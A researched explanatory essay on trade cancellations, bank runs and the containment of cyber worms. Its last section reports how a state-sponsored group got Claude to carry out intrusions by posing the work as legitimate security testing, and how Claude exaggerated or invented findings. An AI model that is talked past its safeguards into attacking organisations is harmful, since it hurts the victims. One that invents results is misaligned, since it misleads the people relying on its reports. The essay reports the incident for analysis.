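The NYSE normally opens each stock with an auction, and the auction price becomes the centre of the first price band. On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff tried to shut down a backup system after maintenance but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), leftover messages from the backup made the main system treat the auctions in 2,824 stocks as complete, so it skipped them and began continuous trading at 9:30 the next morning. One stock's price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. In 84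 stocks, the first trades were so far from market prices that the bands centred on them soon triggered pauses.

At 9:48 the exchange announced that its systems were working normally. Staff did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09. By then brokers had missed the 30-minute deadline for the first trades, but officials could still act on their own initiative. Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023) reproduces the exchange's statement that it would cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks. These trades took place before the bands were in place, at prices further from the reference price than the bands' percentages would have allowed.

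The exchange processed most of the cancellations that day and planned to finish the next. It later paid brokers more than $5.77 million for their losses. The SEC's $9 million penalty came in March 2026, more than three years after the failure. That was too late to help anyone who had traded that morning, but the exchange had already reversed the worst trades.

### Berkshire Hathaway at $185 and $741,971

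On 3 June 2024 the price bands failed. The organisation that runs the shared price feed for NYSE-listed stocks said new software may have caused the fault, which potentially affected 40 stocks (The Lewiston Tribune, 2024). Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway fell from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that about a dozen trades took place at $185.10. The NYSE said it would cancel all trades between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. This cutoff is exactly 3% below $622,390, which matches the threshold for stocks over $50.

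The exchange had halted the stock, but news of the $185 price spread on social media. Many small investors placed market orders, which buy at whatever price is available, apparently hoping to pay $185 when trading resumed. The stock reopened at $648,000 at 11:35:54. It reached $741,971.39 in the next 98 seconds, then fell by more than $100,000 within moments.

The bands were working again but did little to stop the rise. At the reopening price, a 10% band would have allowed trades up to $712,800, and the band rose with the average price.

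The broker Interactive Brokers promptly asked the exchanges to cancel its customers' purchases. The exchanges refused at about 6:30 p.m. because the trades had taken place within the bands. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) puts the loss at about $48 million, after the firm took over many of its customers' trades and the NYSE rejected its claims for compensation.

Its chief executive then wrote to the SEC, asking it to let exchanges cancel trades within the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if most exchanges agree (Galik, 2024, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*). The letter also proposes limiting the bands for stocks priced over $10,000 to 5% or $25,000, whichever is smaller.

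The second proposal is more convincing. A tighter band would have protected these buyers without anyone having to judge afterwards who deserved relief. Discretion to cancel would have let them bet at almost no risk, gaining more than $600,000 a share if the exchange honoured the $185 price and getting their money back if the order went wrong. They could also have protected themselves by setting a maximum price.

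Galik's argument about timing is stronger, because the exchange helped to cause the second error by reviewing the first slowly. It did not cancel the $185 trades until nearly 4 p.m., so $185 remained the last published price throughout the halt. If it had cancelled them before reopening the stock, many buyers would probably have withdrawn their orders.

### Who gains and who loses from a cancellation

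Fairness is the main reason to cancel trades at absurd prices, especially when the losers are small investors, as many were in May 2010. Anyone who bought a $40 share for a cent had little claim to keep it, since the price showed that something had failed. The SEC took a similar view that year, describing cancellation as an extreme step for prices so far from the market that both sides should have suspected an error.

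But the other party to the trade may already have acted on it. Suppose that during the flash crash a trader buys 10,000 shares of a stock for $15 each and immediately sells them for $17 each on another exchange, making $20,000. The stock traded at $40 before the crash, so the 60% line is $16. The exchanges cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The trader now has to deliver 10,000 shares without owning any, and when the price returns to $40, buying them costs $230,000 more than the sale brought in.

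Four firms, including Knight and the high-speed trading firm Getco, told the SEC in 2010 that exchanges should correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. The trader's profit or loss then depends on the corrected price. If the exchange changes the trader's purchase price from $15 to $16, the trader still makes $10,000. If it uses the pre-crash price of $40, the trader loses $230,000, the same as if the trade were cancelled.

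The risk of cancellation also discourages people from buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers. Exchanges may treat the cheapest purchases as errors and take away the profit if the price recovers, but if it stays low, the purchases look genuine and the buyers keep the loss. Getco warned that traders may stop trading until they know which of their positions they still have. A threshold announced in advance reduces this problem, because a buyer in a large event can stay within 30% of the reference price. Buyers still can't be certain, since the exchanges may choose that price afterwards.

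Cancellation can also encourage carelessness, because a broker that expects exchanges to reverse its errors has less reason to pay for checks that prevent them. In June 2010 Nasdaq settled with 20 firms over weak controls against mistaken orders and frivolous requests for review. Each paid $10,000, far less than a large error can cost. Refusing to cancel most of Knight's trades probably did far more to encourage caution.

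### What makes a trade reversible

Exchanges can reverse trades because of how the stock market keeps its records and moves its money. A central record lists every trade and identifies the brokers on both sides. Those brokers have agreed in advance to follow the exchange's rules, so an official can cancel a trade without going to court. This works even when software makes thousands of trades a second, because each trade stays in the record and an official can find it the next morning.

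The third condition is a delay between the trade and its settlement, when the shares and money change hands. Cancelling a trade before settlement mainly means deleting an instruction, while cancelling it afterwards means recovering shares or money that the new owner may have sold or spent.

A mistake over US Bancorp shares in June 2010 raised the question of how long after a trade an exchange should be able to cancel it. Several brokers' customers received ten times as many preferred shares as they should have, and for three days the shares traded at about $80 instead of about $800. The NYSE announced on 23 July that the trades would stand, because its rules required a decision by the next trading morning. Four days later it reinterpreted the rules and said it would cancel the trades.

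The SEC (2014) approved a rule for such cases. Exchanges can now treat several days of trades based on the same false information about a share issue as a single error, but they cannot cancel any that have reached their settlement date. In 2010 share trades settled after three business days, so a cancellation in late July would have been about a month too late. Since May 2024 most American share trades have settled after one business day. Faster settlement reduces the risk that a buyer or seller fails before completing the trade, but it also leaves less time to cancel mistaken trades.

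A blockchain, the type of ledger behind most cryptocurrencies, normally allows no such delay. Many computers keep copies of the same public record, which identifies owners only by account number. A transfer is final within seconds or minutes, and no official can cancel it.

The best-known reversal followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid out money before it reduced the customer's balance, so a thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly. On 17 June 2016 the thief took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. But the fund's code held the ether in a separate account and prevented the thief from moving it for 27 days. This gave Ethereum's users a delay much like the one before stock trades settle.

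The ether could be recovered without identifying the thief, because the public record showed where it had gone and it was still there. On 20 July most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to new software that moved the ether to an account from which the fund's investors could reclaim their money. This took 33 days and the cooperation of people all over the world, whereas exchange officials had processed most of the NYSE's 4,341 cancellations in a day. Some users refused to switch because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger. They kept running the old version, in which the thief still had the ether, under the name Ethereum Classic.

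## Bank runs and the guarantees meant to stop them

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once, each trying to get their money out before the bank runs out of cash. The bank cannot cancel these withdrawals afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades. Because withdrawing is lawful, the threat of a later penalty cannot deter depositors either. Governments have therefore tried to prevent runs mainly with guarantees made in advance.

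### Why it can be rational to run

Customers can withdraw most deposits at any time, but banks put much of the money into loans and bonds that take years to pay off. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a bank in this position can collapse even if its investments are sound and its depositors are sensible.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 and the bank invests the $100,000. The investment doubles in two years, but if the bank sells after one year, it gets only its money back. Everyone knows that 25 depositors will need cash after one year, but nobody knows which ones. The bank therefore offers $1,200 to anyone who withdraws after one year, as a kind of insurance against needing cash early.

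If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $30,000 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $70,000 grows to $140,000, so the 75 who waited get about $1,867 each. More generally, if *f* depositors withdraw early, each one who waits gets

*W* = 2 × (100,000 − 1,200*f*) / (100 − *f*)

If 66 depositors withdraw early, each one who waits gets about $1,224. If 67 do, each one who waits gets about $1,188, less than the $1,200 for withdrawing early. Anyone who expects that many withdrawals is therefore better off withdrawing too, even if they don't need the money. If all 100 try, the bank pays 83 of them in full and gives the next one $400. The last 16 get nothing, so each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others.

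The bank could remove the danger by paying only $1,000 for early withdrawals, since those who waited would then always get $2,000. But its customers would lose the insurance that made the bank worth using.

Diamond and Dybvig considered two remedies, both pre-commitment rules. One is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Depositors who can wait then know that $70,000 will stay invested, so they have no reason to hurry. This works only if the bank knows how many people will really need cash, because if 35 do, ten of them will be unable to withdraw it.

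The other remedy is a government guarantee to make up any shortfall for those who wait. If depositors believe it, only the 25 withdraw, no shortfall occurs, and the government pays nothing. It also no longer matters how fast depositors can move their money.

The guarantee is free only if the bank's investments are good, and often they are not. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied American bank runs from a period when most happened without federal insurance. They found that runs typically led to failure only at banks that were already weak. Strong banks also faced runs, but survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. A government that guarantees a failing bank should therefore expect to pay something.

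### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. Its parent's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds with little risk of default, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure.

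Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. SVB's largest group of bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose rapidly in 2022. SVB did not have to deduct most of the losses from its reported capital while it kept the bonds, but it would if it sold them to pay depositors. Meanwhile, its customers were raising less money and spending their deposits. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 per customer that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally covers.

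*Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) gives a timeline of the run. The Federal Reserve's review adds the bank's overnight warning.

| Eastern Time, March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, 4:06 p.m. | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise capital |
| Wednesday 8, 4:30 p.m. | Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announces that it will close |
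| Thursday 9 | SVB's customers withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | SVB tells supervisors that it expects to lose more than $100 billion on Friday |
| Friday 10, 11:39 a.m. | Regulators close SVB shortly before its Californian branches open |
| Friday 10 | Customers withdraw $18.6 billion from Signature Bank in New York, a fifth of its deposits |
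| Sunday 12 | Regulators close Signature, and the government protects all depositors at both banks |

Less than 44 hours passed between SVB's announcement and its closure. In that time the bank tried to borrow from the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that staff had worked from Thursday afternoon into Friday morning to pledge "as much collateral as humanly possible" (Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023)). This was not enough, and California's regulator declared the bank insolvent because it could not pay what it owed on time, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

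*Lender of Last Resort* (2025) argues that SVB was still solvent and had plenty of collateral, and blames operational limits and regulators' decisions for the inadequate loan. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had too little cash and collateral to cover such large withdrawals. The bank's balance sheet supports the Fed's view. At the end of 2022, its parent had $212 billion in assets, including about $117 billion in securities before most of their losses were deducted. Customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw more than $142 billion. Better preparation would have bought time, but to cover the withdrawals SVB would have had to pledge a large part of its loans as well as its securities.

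On Friday the FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would not get all their money back immediately. On Sunday the government reversed this by using the "systemic risk exception", a legal power to protect uninsured depositors when a bank's failure threatens the wider economy. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six grounds for using it, and the Treasury Secretary made the decision after consulting the President.

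The authorities moved quickly, but it also helped that the main system for large payments between banks was closed for the weekend, which gave them two days without withdrawals. SVB had already been closed, so the guarantee could only limit the damage to its customers and to other banks.

### What supervisors already knew

Depositors brought down SVB in less than two days, but its supervisors had known about one of its main weaknesses for more than two years. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work and summarised the results in *Key Takeaways*. Its examiners noticed problems with how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but SVB failed before they had finished the downgrade.

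Supervisors had rated SVB's ability to meet withdrawals "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. SVB failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, and it changed the assumptions behind its risk measures instead of fully dealing with the risks. The review describes the supervisors as too deliberative because they kept collecting evidence while they sought consensus. It also blames changes made after a 2018 law relaxed the rules for banks of this size, including a heavier burden of proof on supervisors.

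Supervisors therefore detected the problems early enough but were slow to decide and intervene. They could have done little by reacting faster on 9 March, but they might have prevented the run by forcing SVB to reduce its interest rate risk in 2021.

Predicting which banks would fail was harder than it looks in hindsight. Kelly and Rose point out that 722 American banks had unrecorded losses on their bonds of more than half their core capital in late 2022, and nearly all of them survived. The number of unresolved supervisory findings was no better a guide. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 when it failed, while First Republic, a slightly larger Californian bank that failed seven weeks later, had none.

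### Runs in 1984, 2008 and 2023

The economist Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023) compares these runs with earlier ones.

| Bank | Start of run | Deposits insured | Deposits withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 business days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 business days |
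| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 business days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected the next day | 1 day |
| Signature | March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected the next day | 1 day |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 business days |

Continental lost an average of 4.3% of its deposits per business day, and Washington Mutual lost 0.8%. SVB lost deposits about six times as fast as Continental and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. The banks with the fastest runs also had the least deposit insurance, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Continental's customers had only slightly more coverage than Signature's and withdrew their money much more slowly.

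### Twenty-two runs in the payment records

Studies of failed banks miss the runs that banks survive. To find those, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records from Fedwire, the system through which American banks send each other more than $4 trillion a day. They examined 663 banks that used it regularly. For each bank and day they calculated

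*z* = (*n* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *n* is the money the bank received minus the money it sent, *μ* is its average daily figure over the year to February 2023, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies. They counted a run if *z* fell below −5 on any business day from 9 to 14 March. Suppose a bank's payments normally balance, with a standard deviation of $20 million. It would meet the test if it lost more than $100 million in a day. Before the crisis, fewer than 0.2% of the daily figures were that low.

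They excluded payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, because an incoming loan could hide an outflow of deposits. They also excluded any bank that had fallen below −5 during the previous year.

Twenty-two banks met the test. Five did so on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, with two counted on both days. Friday's outflows came mostly after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. Monday's continued throughout the day, so they were not simply orders that customers had prepared over the weekend. The runs were over by Tuesday, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), a summary by the same economists.

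The Sunday guarantee did not prevent Monday's runs, probably because it covered only SVB and Signature. Customers of other banks had to guess whether the government would do the same for them. A guarantee that officials have yet to approve is much weaker than the one in Diamond and Dybvig's model, which is in place before a run starts.

The total value of payments leaving these banks more than tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20%, so a few large depositors must have moved most of the money. The Federal Reserve's system for smaller payments showed no comparable change.

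On average, the 22 banks had less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits than other banks. Eighteen had publicly traded shares. A listed bank had a 7.6% chance of a run, compared with 1.0% for an unlisted one, perhaps because a falling share price alarms all its depositors at once. But many banks with similar accounts had no run. Even with all this information, the economists' statistical model gave the 22 banks an average run probability of only 10.9%, compared with 3.3% for the rest, so a supervisor who had the model on 8 March would still have watched many of the wrong banks.

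The surviving banks got through the run by borrowing. Among the 22 banks for which weekly accounts exist, the typical one lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5%. Three-quarters had more cash after the run than before it, and they generally did not sell bonds. Nearly all borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks first. Only some used the discount window, but those that did borrowed heavily. According to the Richmond Fed, total discount window lending rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March. By the end of June the typical survivor had recovered its deposits, but it had to pay interest rates about 0.4 percentage points higher than other banks. Cipriani and colleagues add in their June 2026 revision that much of the new money was insured.

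### Whether phones and social media made the difference

Many observers blamed technology for the speed of the run on SVB. RAND's *Financial Panic in the Age of Digital Banking and Social Media* (2023), published four days after the bank closed, argued that the next crisis could take only hours and that regulators might need automatic brakes. The Federal Reserve's review also found that social media appeared to have fuelled the run.

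Rose's St. Louis Fed essay casts doubt on the claim that newer technology explains why recent bank runs were faster. Large companies could already withdraw money electronically in the late 1970s. An FDIC official described the 1984 run on Continental as "lightning fast", with wire room staff crying as the orders came in while the lobby stayed calm. Later technology may have saved smaller depositors a few hours to a day or two, but nothing suggests that depositors in 1984 or 2008 waited several days because they could not move their money sooner.

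Kelly and Rose add that banking apps usually limit withdrawals to thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. They also compare the bank runs with runs on five cryptocurrency platforms in 2022. The platforms' customers could withdraw through an app, had no insurance, and discussed the platforms constantly on Twitter, but those runs lasted ten days on average and took only about 21% of the funds.

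Rose wrote the first of these works and co-wrote the second, so they are hardly independent. However, FDIC staff reached a similar conclusion from the three failed banks' own records. Chu, Frazier and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Depositor Flight* that the largest depositors were the most likely to run, even after allowing for how much of their money was uninsured. Most of the money left by wire transfer, according to American Banker's *FDIC*.

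Phones probably helped spread worry about SVB. The bank's customers shared investors, who warned them through private messages and group chats. Kelly and Rose cite reports that these warnings circulated well before the worry reached Twitter, and some investors hesitated to pass them on because they wanted to withdraw their own money first. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analysed 160,000 tweets and found that those about SVB and Signature became significantly more negative before the runs. That could make tweets useful as a warning, but it does not show that they caused anyone to withdraw.

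These banks stood out most because their customers knew one another or worked in the same troubled industries. Continental's large depositors came from many industries and had less reason to act together. A supervisor looking for the next fast run should therefore find out who a bank's biggest depositors are and whether they take advice from the same people.

A delay of a day or two in the run on SVB could have mattered a great deal to the authorities. The bank closed on a Friday morning. If its customers had taken one more day, it could have stayed open until the weekend, and the government might have announced a guarantee or a sale before it failed. Kelly and Rose treat such a delay as unimportant because the run would still have been the fastest on record, which is a reasonable view for a historian.

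### Deposit insurance and its cap

Deposit insurance is the closest real-world equivalent of the guarantee in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and for small depositors it worked as the model predicts. The FDIC (2026) reports that fully insured retail customers generally did not run. At SVB, their balances rose during the crisis.

Deposit insurance is capped so that large depositors, who could lose money, have a reason to watch how their bank behaves and punish it by leaving if it is badly run. The drawback is that many can leave at once. SVB's large depositors tolerated its risks for years and then withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day.

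Full insurance would not have kept all of the depositors. SVB reopened under government control on 13 March with all its deposits guaranteed, but continued to lose deposits until the end of the week. Continental's customers also kept leaving in 1984 after the FDIC had guaranteed everything, though more slowly. PacWest, another Californian bank, announced in May 2023 that its cash and available borrowing came to 188% of its uninsured deposits, but still lost 9.5% of its deposits that week.

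Kelly and Rose explain that companies, unlike the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model, want more from a bank than their money back. They may need a loan next year, or worry about delays and about having to explain why they stayed with a troubled bank. A guarantee can therefore stop customers from rushing to withdraw first without persuading them to stay. This still helps, because a slower loss of deposits gives the bank or its supervisor time to find a buyer.

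### Collateral lodged in advance

A bank can also prepare for a run by arranging in advance to borrow from the central bank. It pledges loans and bonds as collateral, and the central bank works out how much it would lend against them, so the bank only has to ask for the money on the day of a run. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window* notes that these loans can be quick if a bank has signed up and pledged collateral beforehand. SVB was poorly prepared, and Signature had no approved collateral, according to Bank Director's *Who’s Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024).

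Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed making such preparation compulsory. The Group of Thirty, a panel of senior financial figures, made a similar proposal in 2024. In simplified form, its rule is

cash + what the central bank would lend against the collateral ≥ deposits and other debts that could run

The rule does not require a bank to cover insured deposits. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of uninsured deposits, no other debts that could run, and $10 billion in cash. If the central bank lends 90 cents against each dollar of collateral, the bank must pledge about $55.6 billion of assets to cover the remaining $50 billion. SVB's uninsured deposits equalled 72% of its assets, so it would have had to hold at least that share of its assets as cash or pledged collateral, and more after the central bank's discount. The rule would have forced SVB to change its business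 or find safer funding long before March 2023.

However, borrowing cannot rescue a bank that has lost too much money. First Republic borrowed as much as $109 billion from the Federal Reserve and received a $30 billion deposit from 11 large banks. It still failed on 1 May, because its losses on loans and bonds had exceeded its capital at the end of 2022. Kelly and Rose therefore doubt that even a full stock of collateral would end runs on banks with no viable business. They would vary the requirement with each bank's riskiness, to avoid restricting lending by safe banks. A fixed ratio would be less precise, but it would not depend on supervisors making a judgement in time, which they failed to do at SVB.

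On the Sunday after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent against the face value of government-backed bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for $85. Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025), in *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*, conclude that the programme worked as a backstop. But it accounted for only about 7% of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending by 15 March, because most banks that needed money urgently used the discount window, which already existed.

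### Withdrawal limits that may have hastened withdrawals

Money market funds hold short-term debt, and many investors use them like bank accounts, although no government insures them. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC adopted a rule in 2014 for those that lend mainly to companies and local governments. The rule let a fund charge investors a fee or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days if less than 30% of its assets could be turned into cash within a week.

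The suspension resembles the first remedy in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but investors could anticipate it. A fund with $10 billion in assets, of which $3.5 billion is easy to turn into cash, would reach the 30% line after paying out only about $714 million of that cash, or 7% of its assets. The magnet effect applies here too, because an investor who might need money next week has good reason to withdraw before the fund reaches that line.

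In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in large, publicly offered prime money market funds for institutions within two weeks. These funds could charge fees or suspend withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below a set level. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that this possibility had made the run worse. Outflows were larger from funds closer to that level, though those funds also had the least cash, so some investors would probably have left anyway. No fund suspended withdrawals, and the outflows eased after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks that bought the funds' assets.

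In 2023 the SEC abolished funds' power to suspend withdrawals when they reach this line. It also required funds to keep at least 50% of their assets in forms they can turn into cash within a week, up from 30%. Funds for institutions must also charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5% of the assets in a day, unless the cost to the fund is negligible. Investors who leave then bear the cost of their withdrawals, much as if the bank in the example cut its early payment from $1,200 towards $1,000. Investors may still try to leave just before a fee applies, but they risk losing a small percentage of their money instead of access to all of it.

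### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has since begun to address the slow supervision that preceded SVB's failure. In March 2026 it hired outside reviewers to examine the failure again (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). It is also setting clearer standards for formal findings. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision, wants examiners to focus more on weaknesses that could materially harm a bank's finances and less on procedures and paperwork.

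Fewer findings could make the important ones harder to ignore, and 31 open matters at one bank were probably too many. But examiners took more than two years to issue a finding about SVB's interest rate risk, even though it was a serious financial weakness. If the new standards require stronger proof before examiners may act, they will bring back one of the causes of delay that the Federal Reserve identified in 2023. A deadline for acting on serious weaknesses would address that delay more directly.

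Congress is still debating whether to raise the cap on deposit insurance. The FDIC study suggests that a moderate increase would not have saved SVB. According to Banking Dive, SVB's top depositors each held at least $49 million and together held 39% of its deposits. If the cap had been $10 million, 40 times the current one, at least four-fifths of their money would still have been uninsured. That uninsured money would have been about 31% of all the bank's deposits, more than customers withdrew on 9 March.

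## Containing cyber intrusions that spread in minutes

A government can calm depositors by guaranteeing their money, but it has no similar way to persuade a network intruder to stop. Punishment is also a weak deterrent, since many intruders are anonymous or work from countries that protect them. Defenders therefore have to limit how far an intrusion can spread, often before anyone has noticed it.

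### How a worm grows and runs out of targets

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The simplest kind tries internet addresses at random. The number of infected computers doubles at regular intervals at first, but growth slows as the worm increasingly finds computers that already have it. If *a* is the infected share of all vulnerable computers, and *K* is the rate at which each infected computer infects others at the start, then

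growth rate of *a* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

While *a* is small, the infected share doubles every 0.69/*K*. As *a* approaches 1, the last factor brings growth to a halt.

The Slammer worm, which attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At that doubling rate, each infected computer infects another about every 12 seconds. If infections grew logistically from one computer out of 75,000, half would be infected after about 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% less than half a minute later.

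The Slammer worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged the networks. Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Slammer contained no code to destroy anything, but the congestion disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

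Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was fast for people, though the traffic was unusually easy to recognise and block. Blocking it relieved the congestion but saved hardly any computers, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected. A one-hour response would have been much more effective against the Code Red worm of 2001, which doubled every 37 minutes. By the same formula, Code Red would have needed more than 11 hours to reach half of the 359,000 computers it infected.

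Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months before the worm appeared. If nine in ten of the victims had installed it, the worm would have found new targets a tenth as often and doubled every 85 seconds. It would still have reached half of the 7,500 unpatched computers in about 18 minutes, too soon for most people to react on a Saturday.

Defenders can also cut off infected computers. An outbreak shrinks if each infected computer infects, on average, fewer than one other before it is disconnected. To achieve this, defenders had about 53 minutes to disconnect each computer infected with Code Red, which an alert team might manage, but only 12 seconds for Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

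### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017 did far more damage. WannaCry, which began spreading on 12 May, locked files and demanded payment. It forced England's National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

A security researcher stopped WannaCry's damage the same day, partly by luck. Before locking any files, the worm tried to contact a certain web address, and it went no further if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address, so the researcher registered it to track the worm, which activated a kill switch. The worm is still spreading. The researcher's own account, MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), estimates that WannaCry reached between 3 million and 16 million computers but locked only a couple of hundred thousand.

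Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya had no kill switch. It began on 27 June inside a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread through the networks of companies that used it. It could use stolen passwords as well as the flaw WannaCry exploited, so it also infected computers where that flaw had been fixed. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion.

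The shipping company Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its worldwide network, and by then the NotPetya worm had wrecked most of it. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 office computers in ten days, and estimated its loss at up to $300 million. NotPetya stopped mostly because it had no more connected computers to infect.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
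| US government formally blames a state | December 2017 (North Korea) | February 2018 (Russia) |
| US announces first charges | September 2018 | October 2020 |
| Time from outbreak to charges | Almost 16 months | Almost 40 months |

American prosecutors charged one North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya. Investigators did the difficult work of identifying them, but neither country hands such suspects over to American courts.

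### How quickly human intruders move

In many of the costliest intrusions, people carry out part of the attack by hand. After getting into one computer, they look for passwords to the rest of the network. The time they take to reach a second machine is called the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. It describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

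CrowdStrike sells protection against these intruders, so it benefits when customers worry about speed. It can also time only the intrusions it detects. Mandiant, which has the same commercial interest, has reported a similar trend in how long intruders take to hand access to one another, so the direction is probably right even if the average is doubtful. CrowdStrike (2026) gave no newer average in its August report but described an intruder who stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

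MalwareTech doubts that AI explains the trend, because breakout times were already falling in 2021 and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. MalwareTech also points out that the whole organisation has 29 minutes to respond, including the time needed for approvals. If removing the intruder takes 30 minutes, the defenders will be a minute late even if their software detects the break-in instantly. Many firms take days, because the team that sees the alarm has no authority to disconnect anything.

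### What AI has changed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an intrusion campaign run largely by AI. In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group had got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

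Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on each intrusion every four hours could in principle supervise 24 at once. The operators still had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work.

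Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. That is slow compared with a 29-minute breakout, but the company could cut off the group's access to the model, which none of the victims could do. This description of events covers only Claude, and it comes from Anthropic, which also promotes Claude for cyber defence.

Banning accounts does not stop intruders who run an open model, which anybody can download, on their own computers. In 2025 open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has since measured smaller gaps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says attacks cost less partly because of cheap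 open models, but that attackers are not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

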